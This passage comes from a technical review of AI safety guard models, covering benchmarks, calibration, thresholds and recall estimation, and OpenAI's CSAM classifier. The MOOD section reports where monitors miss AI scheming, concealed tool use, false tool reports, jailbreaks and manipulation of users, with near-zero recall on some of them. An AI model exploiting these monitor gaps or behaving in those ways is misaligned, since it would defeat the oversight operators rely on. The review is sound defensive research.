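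The other comparisons are more informative. Rewriting without deletion produced a guard that caught every harmful finance prompt, but with a precision of only 50%. Deletion without rewriting, which does not change the share of harmful examples, raised F1 from 71 to 77, half the gain from the full method.

The category scores are better evidence that the method makes a guard use the policy, because flagging more prompts could hardly raise a score from 2 to 39. After ordinary fine-tuning, the Llama guard flagged more than half of the harmful finance prompts but almost never named the right rule. It had probably learned a fixed meaning for each category number, which renumbering prevents.

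Augmented Policy Training roughly halved the share of violations that the guard missed, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Misses fell from 92% to 45% for the impartiality rule, and from 10% to 5% for social media headline risk, which overlaps more with ordinary safety categories.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a related method for images, avoids the one-way labels by pairing each training image with one policy that prohibits it and one that allows it. The 1,908 pairs have equal numbers of both answers, so a guard cannot do well on them by flagging more.

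Adding more policy text to the training data may not be enough. When *UniGuard* (2026) added policies from the training part of PolicyGuardBench, its small guard's score on that benchmark rose from 64.78 to 70.26 but barely improved on two others. *DynaGuard* applies the approach on a much larger scale, with a training set of 40,000 custom policies.

### Guards built for rules written at the time of use

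OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-Safeguard to reason in writing from whatever policy the user supplies. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes an internal test in which the model receives several policies at once, and an answer counts as correct only if it is right under all of them.

| Model | All policies correct |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal guard) | 52.2% |
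| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 120B | 46.3% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, the general model | 32.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, the general model | 32.1% |

These scores look low partly because a guard must judge every policy correctly. With ten policies and independent errors, a guard that was right 92.6% of the time on each would get all ten right only 46.3% of the time. The guards beat the general models they came from by 12 to 14 points, the opposite of the pattern with the finance rules. Training guards to reason from supplied policies may avoid the overfitting that fixed categories cause, but OpenAI's test policies may also resemble its training policies. On ToxicChat, where the guards received one short policy, the gain was only 3 to 4 points.

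Mistral designed Shieldstral, its yes-or-no guard, for the same purpose and built a test of how well guards adapt. The test has 52 narrow categories grouped into 26 subcategories and 12 broad classes, and each of these 90 headings has one fixed question. For each heading, a language model wrote one text that fits it and another that fits only a neighbouring heading. If the question is whether a text describes deliberate physical harm, for example, the second text might describe a kidnapping. A guard that only recognises harm in general would answer yes to both. A second language model checked the items, and Mistral discarded those with wrong labels.

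GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B has an F1 of 94.1 on this test, and Shieldstral has 91.3. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5, with 4 billion parameters, has 91.8, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard ran at its highest reasoning setting with a separate policy prompt for each category, and Nemotron also reasoned before answering. Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters and outputs a single token, so for a busy service, GPT-OSS-Safeguard's 2.8-point lead may not be worth the extra delay and computation.

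Results on a separate validation set show how Shieldstral came to do well. Before any safety training, the base model answered no to every question and was right 37.8% of the time, so about 62% of the correct answers are yes. A guard that always answered yes would have an F1 score of 76.7. The false-positive rates below are also calculated from this share of yes answers.

| Training | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
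|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 90.8 | 46.0 | 8 | 61.1 |
| Public datasets and generated examples | 75.9 | 95.0 | 50 | 84.4 |
| Merged model | 92.0 | 85.7 | 12 | 88.7 |

*Shieldstral* attributes a gain of 23.3 points to the generated examples, but they also made the guard wrongly return "yes" for half of the items where the answer was no. Mistral then merged three models by interpolating between their weights: the guard trained on all the data, the guard trained on public data alone and, with a small weight, a general chat model. Merging cut the false-positive rate to about 12%, with only some loss of recall. Both merging and the generated examples therefore contributed a lot to the final guard's ability to separate neighbouring categories.

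None of the test's narrow categories exactly matches a training category, but 10 of the 12 broad classes have a loose counterpart in training. Mistral used different language models to write the test set, but much the same technique that had produced 4.4 million of Shieldstral's training examples. This probably helped Shieldstral, which makes the higher score of OpenAI's guard more impressive.

OpenAI states that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which reasons directly from a policy, and suggests a dedicated classifier for more complex risks. The labels may not have to come from people, since *BARRED* generates training examples for a custom policy and has several models debate whether each label is correct. Small models trained on these examples consistently beat leading proprietary models and dedicated guards. A guard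 that takes its policy as input is most useful when the rules change often or nobody has yet collected or generated training examples.

### Rules from eight fields

The *Poly-Guard* dataset (renamed *PolyGuard* in its final version, the same name as the multilingual guard) takes its rules from more than 150 policy documents in eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation such as the EU AI Act. GPT-4o extracted more than 1,000 rules from these documents. Language models with few safeguards then wrote texts that break a given rule and harmless texts on the same topic that comply with it.

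The makers tested 19 guards. The table shows five of them on finance and law, with precision calculated from the published F1 and recall.

| Guard | Finance F1 | Finance recall | Finance precision | Law F1 | Law recall | Law precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 90.4 | 86.0 | 95 | 80.2 | 74.3 | 87 |
| WildGuard | 86.5 | 77.1 | 99 | 76.4 | 63.8 | 95 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 64.6 | 82.8 | 53 | 62.2 | 86.6 | 49 |
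| Llama Guard 4 | 58.5 | 60.6 | 57 | 56.6 | 65.8 | 50 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 49.6 | 49.0 | 50 | 44.2 | 49.2 | 40 |

The dataset aims for equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, so a guard that flagged items at random would have a precision of about 50%. On texts about law, none of the three Llama Guards does better. They often flag texts about forged documents or fabricated evidence, for example, but they flag the harmless ones at least as often as the harmful ones. Llama Guard 2 has a higher F1 than its successors in both fields mainly because it flags more texts, both harmful and harmless.

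The same guards do much better in cybersecurity, where all three have F1 scores above 80. General safety training covers malware and phishing far more than it covers misconduct by lawyers. Hosted services have even larger gaps. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught none of the harmful finance texts and 12.7% of those in the messaging part of social media.

The scores are hard to compare with those on Mistral's test. A low score may only show that a guard's built-in policy omits some of a field's rules, unless the guard is given those rules with each text. *GSPR* gives academic integrity as an example of a policy that common guards may misinterpret even when they are given it.

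### Withholding whole kinds of harm

Released guards have trained on so much safety data that it is hard to find a kind of harm that is new to them. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues solved this problem in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) by training their own guards on restricted data. Their benchmark is MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

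The guards' training set has 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The prompts come from an existing public dataset. A language model wrote responses with varying amounts of harm, and another model scored them. The researchers kept seven kinds of bad behaviour by an AI assistant out of this set and built a test set for each. To check that these behaviours were absent, they had a language model search samples of the training data. It usually flagged them in less than 1% of conversations, and most of those flags were mistakes.

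MOOD measures recall at a 1% false-positive rate. It sets the threshold so that 1% of the 2,160 safe in-domain test conversations, about 22, score above it. Recall is the share of conversations in each harmful set that score above the same threshold. Because the false-positive rate is fixed, a guard cannot raise its recall just by flagging more conversations of every kind.

They also added a second signal to the guard, which measures how far a conversation is from the safe training conversations. The guard represents each conversation as a list of numbers, x, taken from its final hidden layer at the last token. The Mahalanobis distance is

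D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where μ is the average of x over the safe training conversations and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. With a single number, D is just the distance from the average in standard deviations.

With several features, D also takes account of unusual combinations of values. Suppose two features each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same straight-line distance from the average, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9, because the second point combines a high value of one feature with a low value of the other.

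The combined score is the guard's score plus λ times the distance. The researchers chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on harmful in-domain conversations, and they used none of the withheld kinds of content to choose it. The table gives recall for a guard built on Gemma 2 9B.

| Test set | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, in-domain | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |
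| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| False reports about tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |

The paper gives average recalls of 38.8% and 44.8%, but these include the in-domain set. Across the seven withheld kinds alone, the averages are 31.3% and 38.1%. The *MOOD Bench Leaderboard* also includes the in-domain set in its overall score, although it describes the score as an average over out-of-domain sets. On false reports about tools, the leaderboard gives the combined method 17.4%, compared with 2.7% in the paper.

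Detection nearly fails for insecure code and for both kinds of deception about tools. Larger models do not solve this. The researchers built guards on six models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and all six had 0.0% recall on insecure code. The training labels did not indicate that insecure code counts as harmful, so the guards lacked a rule as well as examples.

Supplying a rule helped a little in one case. A chat model given written principles and no safety training caught 14.7% of the hidden tool use, about five times as much as the guard, but only 50.1% of the harmful in-domain conversations.

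The distance measure can cause many false alarms, because unfamiliar text is often harmless. In a test on safe conversations translated into Swahili, the guard alone flagged none, while the guard with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to estimate μ and Σ cut the rate to 7.6% without lowering average recall. An operator can correct this kind of false alarm with a few examples, but only after noticing it. The test included no harmful Swahili conversations, so the guard alone may have flagged nothing because it rarely flags Swahili at all.

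More varied training data helped with some kinds of harm. When the 9B guard also trained on six of the seven withheld kinds, its recall on the seventh rose from 37% to 82% for scheming and from 3% to 41% for hidden tool use, but reached only 2% for insecure code. The researchers also trained a separate guard on each extra kind and counted a conversation as caught if any of these guards flagged it. This gave 58% recall for scheming, compared with 82% for the single guard, so part of the gain came from training on the six kinds together. For extreme flattery, the two approaches gave almost the same recall, 58% and 59%.

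*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) found a much smaller drop in performance with a guard that checks whether the recorded actions of a web-browsing agent comply with a policy. Training left out one of five domains at a time. F1 was about 93% on the domains used in training and averaged 90.9% on those left out. The guard does the same job in every domain and has the relevant policy in its input, whereas a guard tested on MOOD has to recognise a kind of wrongdoing that neither its training labels nor its input describes. This result is encouraging for an operator who moves a guard to a new setting with written rules, but it is little evidence of how a guard would handle harms that nobody has thought to write a rule for.

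### Newly written harmful content

Researchers can also test existing detectors on harmful text written for the test. For *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) had language models write comments for real Reddit threads. Each model received an invented user profile, with a biography and interests, and a harmful strategy, such as using a sensitive topic to provoke people. Five people judged a sample of 100 harmful and harmless comments, and their majority verdict matched the intended label 96% of the time.

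OpenAI's moderation service, Perspective API and two early versions of Llama Guard caught an average of 13.5% of the new trolling comments, compared with 24.2% and 28.7% of two older trolling datasets. A second set of new comments followed the categories of an older dataset of abusive language. The detectors caught 31.1% of these new comments and 63.2% of the older dataset.

The detectors also missed more than 70% of the older trolling comments, so new text does not explain most of their failure on trolling. Their policies probably do not cover much trolling. They may have missed even more of the new comments because these were subtle as well as new, since the language models that wrote them tend to avoid openly abusive wording. All the detectors date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages do not describe current detectors.

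### Memorised test data

New test items also help to check for memorisation. Because public test sets are on the web and language models train on web text, a guard or its underlying model may have seen the test prompts and perhaps their labels. If so, its score partly measures memory, and it will do worse on new prompts of the same kind. Training on another part of the same dataset is different because it does not give the guard the answers to particular test items.

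Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, report that the detector protectai-v2 had an F1 of 1.000 on their own 50-item test, which overlaps with public data. Its F1 was 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors, a 200-item set that they treat as unseen by the detectors. They take this as evidence of memorisation.

However, the two tests also differ in content. The 50-item test contains prompt injections and jailbreaks, while JBB-Behaviors measures whether a detector recognises harmful requests. A detector built to find prompt injections could let through plainly worded harmful requests because they contain no injection, and so score zero without having memorised anything. The 50-item test is also so small that even a perfect score is compatible with a true error rate of about 6%.

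The detector's F1 of zero also depends on the threshold. The published results for other detectors imply that half of the 200 items are harmful, so flagging every item would give an F1 of 0.667. The results table supposedly gives each detector's best F1 across all thresholds, but zero cannot be the best for a detector with an adjustable threshold. This detector's area under the ROC curve is 0.600, a little better than chance.

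*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models. The top scorer fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on new ones. The model could have memorised public prompts, but the new prompts could also be harder or follow a different policy. To distinguish these causes, researchers would need to write new prompts under the old policy, match them to the old ones in topic and difficulty, and include guards whose training data they know.

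## Thresholds, calibration and evidence from live use

Harmful content is usually much rarer in a product's live traffic than in test sets. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 live messages are harmful, and the guard has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. Those rates give an F1 of 92.3% on a balanced test set. In every 100,000 live messages, the guard flags 90 harmful messages and 4,995 harmless ones, so precision is 1.8% and F1 is 3.5%.

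Raising recall hardly helps. Even if the guard caught all 100 harmful messages, precision would be only 2.0%, because the false alarms come from the 99,900 harmless ones. Rearranging the precision formula gives the false-positive rate f that a service needs for a given precision, with p for prevalence and r for recall:

f = p / (1 − p) × r × (1 − precision) / precision.

With p = 0.001 and r = 0.9, 50% precision requires a false-positive rate of 0.09%, and 90% precision requires 0.01%. The table keeps recall at 90%, but in practice a stricter threshold would also lower recall.

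| False-positive rate | Harmless messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 90% |

Public test sets are too small to measure false-positive rates as low as 0.01%. If a guard flags none of n harmless items, its actual false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% therefore requires about 30,000 harmless items with no false alarms. The usual ToxicChat test set has about 2,500 harmless prompts, and XSTest has 250.

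Live traffic is more useful for estimating a guard's false-positive rate because it can give an upper limit without any labelling. If harm is rare and the guard flags 0.2% of all messages, its false-positive rate cannot be much above 0.2%.

### Thresholds on new data

A threshold set on one collection of harmless items, as in the MOOD benchmark, gives the intended false-positive rate only on data whose harmless items have a similar spread of scores. If more of the harmless items in a new source have high scores, the same threshold produces more false positives.

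In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on GuardReasoner's data and applied it to nine test sets. The first two columns of figures show results at a threshold of 0.5 when the model reasons before giving its verdict.

| Test set | False-positive rate | Recall | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 6.7% | 88.4% | 27.3% |
| WildGuardMix, prompts | 7.9% | 88.3% | 23.7% |
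| Aegis 1.0 | 11.0% | 86.6% | 22.4% |
| SafeRLHF | 23.8% | 52.7% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 24.8% | 95.2% | 19.0% |
| HarmBench, responses | 44.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |

An operator who chose a threshold of 0.5 based on the ToxicChat result would get a false-positive rate more than six times as high on HarmBench. Differences in policy probably contribute. The model's false-positive rate is about the same on SafeRLHF and OpenAI Moderation, but its recall differs by more than 40 percentage points.

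The figures in the last column are optimistic for live use, because they assume a separate threshold for each test set, chosen to hold false positives to 1% on that set. An operator has to choose the threshold before knowing which messages are harmless. When harm is rare, though, a sample of the product's own traffic is a good substitute for labelled harmless data. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, a threshold that flags the highest-scoring 1% of messages has a false-positive rate between 0.9% and 1%. This limits the number of flags but does not show how many harmful messages the guard misses.

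### Whether a score is a probability

An operator could also work out the threshold from the costs of errors, if the guard's score were a reliable probability of harm. For a message with probability s of being harmful, passing it has an average cost of s × (cost of a miss), and flagging it has an average cost of (1 − s) × (cost of a false alarm). Flagging is cheaper when

s > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

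If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 0.1. This works only if the guard is calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the messages it scores at 0.1 are harmful.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts verdicts into groups by confidence, which is the probability the guard gave to the label it chose, and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that were right:

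ECE = Σ (share of verdicts in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

Suppose a guard gives 100 verdicts. One group of 80 has an average confidence of 95%, but only 68 (85%) are right. The other group of 20 has an average confidence of 60%, and 13 (65%) are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.09, or 9%.

A low ECE does not make a guard useful. In the traffic described above, a guard that called every message safe with 99.9% confidence would have an ECE of zero but miss every harmful message.

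Calibration also depends on prevalence. If a guard is perfectly calibrated on a balanced test set, a score of 0.9 means the odds are 9 to 1 that an item is harmful. If only one message in 1,000 is harmful and nothing else changes, the odds at that score fall to 9 × 0.001 / 0.999, or about 0.009, which is a 0.9% chance that the message is harmful.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) was the main early study of guards' calibration. It tested nine guards on 12 public datasets and found that most were overconfident, with the majority of verdicts at 90% to 100% confidence. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts (14.4%), and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses (11.4%). ECE differed widely between datasets. WildGuard's was 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests and 33.8% on OpenAI Moderation.

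On prompts rewritten by jailbreak attacks, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%. Most of that ECE would have to come from correct verdicts that WildGuard gave with too little confidence. An F1 of 92.8 means that at most about 13% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence cannot add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts.

### Temperature scaling

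Temperature scaling is the standard repair for overconfidence. It takes the log-odds z of a score, divides them by a single number T, and turns the result back into a probability:

new score = 1 / (1 + exp(−z / T)).

A developer chooses T on labelled data so that the new scores fit the labels as well as possible. With T = 3, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.82 and a score of 0.95 becomes 0.73, both closer to 0.5. Dividing by a positive number never changes the order of the items, so the ROC curve and the recall at a 1% false-positive rate stay the same. Verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 do not change either. An operator who used a threshold of 0.9 must convert it, because the item that used to score 0.99 now scores below 0.9.

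Liu, Huang and colleagues found temperature scaling more useful for responses. They recommend contextual calibration for prompts, which measures a guard model's bias towards one label on inputs with no content, then corrects for it. This method needs no labelled data and, unlike temperature scaling, can change verdicts.

### Over-flagging and under-flagging

Later work has added general chat models to the comparison and treated calibration separately from the kind of errors a model makes. For the benchmark *Safety-Flag* (July 2026), Hu took about 200 items from each of seven safety datasets, roughly half of them harmful, and had six chat models decide whether to flag each one. T is the temperature that best calibrated each model.

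| Model | Harmless flagged | Harmful missed | ECE | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 36.8% | 9.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 19.7% | 5.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 16.8% | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 12.6% | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 19.5% | 8.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 12.7% | 2.7 |

Llama 3.1 flags nearly everything, while OLMo 2 misses more than half of the harmful items. OLMo 2 also has almost the lowest ECE, so choosing a model by calibration alone could favour the one that misses the most harmful items.

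These profiles were stable in several checks. Leaving out any one dataset did not change the ranking of the models from over-flagging to under-flagging. Results barely varied across three random seeds, but this is weak evidence because the models always gave their most probable answer, which left little room for variation. Rewording the policy did not change the direction of the errors in 11 of 12 tests.

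Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" was more disruptive. It reversed the apparent leaning towards harm or safety in four of 12 tests, all with Gemma 2 or OLMo 2. Part of the apparent leaning in those two models is therefore a preference for one answer letter.

All six models were overconfident, with an average confidence of 94% and an average accuracy of 74%. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half the items and tested it on the other half, where ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. But Llama 3.1 still had an ECE of roughly 13% and still flagged 85% of the harmless items.

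The order of the scores matters more when people review the uncertain cases. Sending the least confident half of the items to reviewers lowered the error rate on the other half from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma 2, but OLMo 2's was still 24.7%. Temperature scaling cannot improve these results either. A busy service could not review half of its traffic, so the gains in practice would be smaller.

Hu tested four guards from 2024 on the same items as the chat models, except for a dataset of everyday moral judgements. All four had lower false-alarm rates than the chat models' average of 32.9%, although Llama 3.1 alone raises that average by about ten points. On datasets with no known overlap with their training data, the guards had an average expected calibration error of 13%, against 20.5% for the chat models. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items, and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly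 because its policy covers only four types of harm.

The study also works out which chat model's misses and false alarms would do the least damage overall at different prevalences. OLMo 2 does best when 1% of items are harmful, even if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The calculation leaves out the option of having no guard, which would do better still. Per 1,000 messages, OLMo 2 would raise about 97 false alarms to catch between four and five harmful messages, so it is better than no guard only if a miss is at least 21 times as bad as a false alarm. For some harms it clearly is, but for mild profanity the operator would do better to raise the threshold or leave the guard out.

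### Reasoning at strict false-positive rates

Written reasoning can improve a guard's average accuracy but lower its recall at the low false-positive rates that live services need. Chegini and colleagues compared verdicts with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by up to 11.1 points among their fine-tuned models. But for their fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, recall at a 1% false-positive rate, averaged over the safety datasets, was 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without.

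They traced the loss to the scores. Many scores lay between 0.3 and 0.7 without reasoning, but with reasoning most were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those for wrong verdicts. In one example, a chat model gave a safe message a 9% probability of being unsafe before it began to reason, and this rose to 99% as it wrote.

A strict limit on false positives makes a classifier miss many harmful prompts when it scores some harmless prompts above most of the harmful ones. On ToxicChat, the reasoning model flagged 67 of every 1,000 harmless prompts at a threshold of 0.5. A 1% limit on false positives allows only ten, so the threshold has to rise above the scores of the other 57. If the model is nearly certain that those 57 are harmful, the higher threshold also excludes most of the harmful prompts. Extreme scores alone would not cause this, because stretching every score leaves the order unchanged.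 Temperature scaling doesn't help for the same reason.

The effect also appeared in QwQ-32B, a general model built for reasoning, which had an average recall of 16.8% with reasoning and 30.6% without. When the model was asked to state its confidence as a number, recall fell to 15.5% and 10.0% respectively, and on several datasets it was zero under a 1% limit. A model that mostly answers with a few round numbers leaves the operator few thresholds to choose from.

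Some of the loss is recoverable. Telling QwQ-32B to flag only content that it was at least 90% certain was unsafe raised its recall on ToxicChat with reasoning on from 21.5% to 40.1%, although it still did worse overall with reasoning than without. Averaging the scores with and without reasoning worked well in a related task, detecting answers that a source text does not support. On one dataset for that task, recall was 70.6% with reasoning, 26.6% without and 79.2% with the average. Reasoning helped on that dataset, even at a strict threshold, because the model made few confident false alarms there.

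Even a guard with 40% recall at a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of only 3.8% in the rare-harm example, because it would catch 40 harmful messages and flag 999 harmless ones.

### OpenAI's image classifier

Companies rarely publish how their safety classifiers perform in use. In April, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) complained in *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* that tools for detecting child sexual abuse material (CSAM) were widely deployed with almost no published account of where they fail. On November 16, OpenAI (2026) released a model card, a document on a model's data, performance and limits, for a new CSAM image classifier. The card covers offline tests on labelled images and an online evaluation. The classifier judges images, but the measurement problems are the same as for text.

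The offline data came from past cases, through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. Labelled cases make it possible to measure recall, and Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, draw attention to a large gap between racial groups that an overall recall figure would have hidden. The main signal detected 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed 38.7% of the images tagged as showing Black children, about two and a half to four times the 9.7% to 15.5% it missed for the other groups.

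The online evaluation used images that people had uploaded. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, and that flagged images would be about twice as likely to be abusive. The second estimate follows from the first, since finding the same number of abusive images in 52% as many flags makes precision 1 / 0.52 ≈ 1.9 times as high.

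These ratios don't determine either tool's precision. If 10% of the old tool's flags were correct, about 19% of the new tool's would be, and if 40% were correct, the new figure would be 77%. The 48% drop is in all flags, so false flags must have fallen by more, by 53% in the first case and 80% in the second.

Results from three early partners measure different things. Reviewers at fal, a platform for generating images and video, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material, which measures precision at a strict threshold. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, but that rate depends on the company's rules and the user's other actions as well as on whether the flags were correct. SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, which measures recall only among cases that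 someone had already identified.

The card also lists several limits, which ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) summarises. ROOST, a nonprofit that makes safety tools, worked with OpenAI on the launch. The classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not tested it on video. Precision on held-out test data can differ greatly from precision on live traffic, as it does in the rare-harm example. The card calls for shared, independent benchmarks, which would at least let operators compare tools on the same images.

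### Estimating recall in live traffic

An operator can estimate precision by reviewing a sample of flagged items. Recall is much harder to estimate because it depends on the harmful items that the guard passed, which reviewers rarely see. OpenAI found that two classifiers caught about the same number of abusive images, which implies that their recall was about equal on that traffic, but that recall could have been 90% or 30%. Counting flags over time does not measure recall either. ROOST points out that figures from child-safety hotlines reflect how much abuse people detect and report, which can rise when tools improve even if the amount of abuse does not.

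The direct solution is to review a random sample of the items that the guard passed. If reviewers find h harmful items among n, and the guard passed U items in total, the estimate is

recall = T / (T + U × h / n),

where T is the number of harmful items among those flagged. In the rare-harm example, the guard passed 94,915 messages, ten of them harmful. A sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. Finding none is compatible with a harmful share of up to about 0.3%, or 285 missed messages, so the operator could conclude only that recall is above roughly 24%.

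A useful estimate requires a far larger sample from a longer period. Reviewers would have to read around 285,000 messages to find about 30 missed ones, which would give a 95% interval for recall of about 87% to 93%.

At this scale, even rare mistakes by reviewers can distort the estimate of recall. If they wrongly marked one harmless message in 1,000 as harmful, they would add about 285 false finds to the 30 real ones, and the estimate would drop from 90% to 46%. A second review of everything marked harmful would remove most of these mistakes and take little work, since it would cover only a few hundred messages.

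Reviewers can reduce their work by sampling more heavily from messages that score just below the threshold. They then weight each harmful message they find by the inverse of its chance of selection, so one from a group sampled at 10% counts as ten. Some random sampling of the lowest-scoring messages is still necessary, because a review limited to messages just below the threshold could overlook a whole kind of harm, as the guards in the MOOD benchmark did when they caught none of the insecure code at a 1% false-positive rate.

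A cheaper way to estimate recall is to run a second guard on the same traffic and count the harmful messages that each guard finds and that both find. If each finds 80 and 72 are found by both, the estimated total number of harmful messages is 80 × 80 / 72, or about 89. This calculation assumes that the two guards miss messages independently. Guards trained on similar data probably miss many of the same messages, in which case the true total is higher and recall is lower than estimated.

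## Deletion tests of highlighted words and phrases

Reviewers of flagged messages can work faster if the guard highlights words to explain its verdict, but the highlights mislead them if the verdict depended on something else. Researchers have tested whether the verdicts of LEG and ARBITER, the two guards from the cross-dataset experiments, depend on the highlighted words by removing those words and running each guard again.

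LEG computes its verdict and its highlights side by side. The encoder turns each token i of a prompt into a list of numbers, h_i, which also carries information about the surrounding text. LEG then forms a weighted average of these lists,

v = Σ α_i h_i,

where the weights α_i add up to 1. One final layer computes the verdict from v, while the other takes each h_i separately and labels the token safe or unsafe. The word labels do not use the weights, so LEG can leave a token unmarked even when it counts heavily in the verdict.

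ARBITER writes its verdict first and then lists exact words or phrases from the prompt.

### Where the word labels come from

Both guards learned to highlight from labels produced by GPT-4o-mini. Islam and Surdeanu asked it why a prompt was safe and then why the same prompt was unsafe. One of their examples is "Tell me how to hack into an account and steal personal data". GPT-4o-mini answered the first question by saying that the prompt was unsafe and listing "hack into" and "steal personal data". It answered the second by listing "hack", "steal personal data" and "account". The labels keep only the overlap, "hack" and "steal personal data".

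GPT-4o-mini rejected the false premise often enough to label 65.7% of the prompts in Aegis 2.0, 66.7% in WildGuardMix and 85.8% in ToxicChat. LEG learned only the verdict from the unlabelled prompts, which probably include many of the ambiguous ones, where a leading question is most likely to change a model's answer.

The explanation score is the F1 of a guard's marked words against these labels. It measures plausibility, because GPT-4o-mini chose the labelled words without information about how LEG reaches a verdict. The labels for a given test prompt are also the same for versions of LEG trained on different data, even when their verdicts differ.

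GPT-4o-mini's labels agree only moderately with human judgement. One expert marked the unsafe words in 50 prompts from each test set. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.54 on Aegis 2.0, 0.55 on WildGuardMix and 0.44 on ToxicChat. Many disagreements were over where a phrase ends, such as whether to mark "kill" or "kill someone". LEG large scored between 50 and 66 against the expert's labels, 13 to 17 points lower than against GPT-4o-mini's, so it seems to have learned some patterns specific to GPT-4o-mini's labels as well as what makes a prompt harmful.

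Guards that explain their verdicts in free text do much worse on a similar measure. In *TRACE*, three such guards had token-level F1 scores of 10% to 15% against evidence selected mostly by language models. The length of the explanations may partly account for the low scores. If the score counts the whole explanation, a 50-token explanation that includes all eight tokens of the reference evidence gets 28%.

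### The comparison with LIME and SHAP

Islam and Surdeanu compared LEG's highlights with those of two general methods for explaining a trained model. LIME removes random groups of words from a prompt, records how the model's score changes, and fits a simple formula that gives each word a weight. SHAP hides words in many combinations and credits each word with its average effect on the score. The table gives in-domain explanation scores for the large models and for an encoder trained to label words but not to give verdicts.

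| Method | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEG | 79.6 | 75.8 | 66.0 |
| Word labels only | 69.5 | 70.4 | 45.5 |
| SHAP | 45.9 | 39.9 | 21.5 |
| LIME | 31.7 | 33.4 | 17.7 |

The researchers interpret the low scores of LIME and SHAP as evidence that explaining a model after training is less effective. But LEG was trained on the kind of labels used to score it, while LIME and SHAP used such labels only to choose a threshold. LIME and SHAP were also explaining a different guard, the encoder trained on verdicts alone. If that guard relied on odd words, a correct explanation would score badly on this test.

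Models sometimes rely on evidence that a person would not. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, removed the questions from a reading-comprehension test, and their model still chose the same answer for 64% of the items. A faithful explanation of those answers would often have to leave out the question, even though a person explaining them would point to it.

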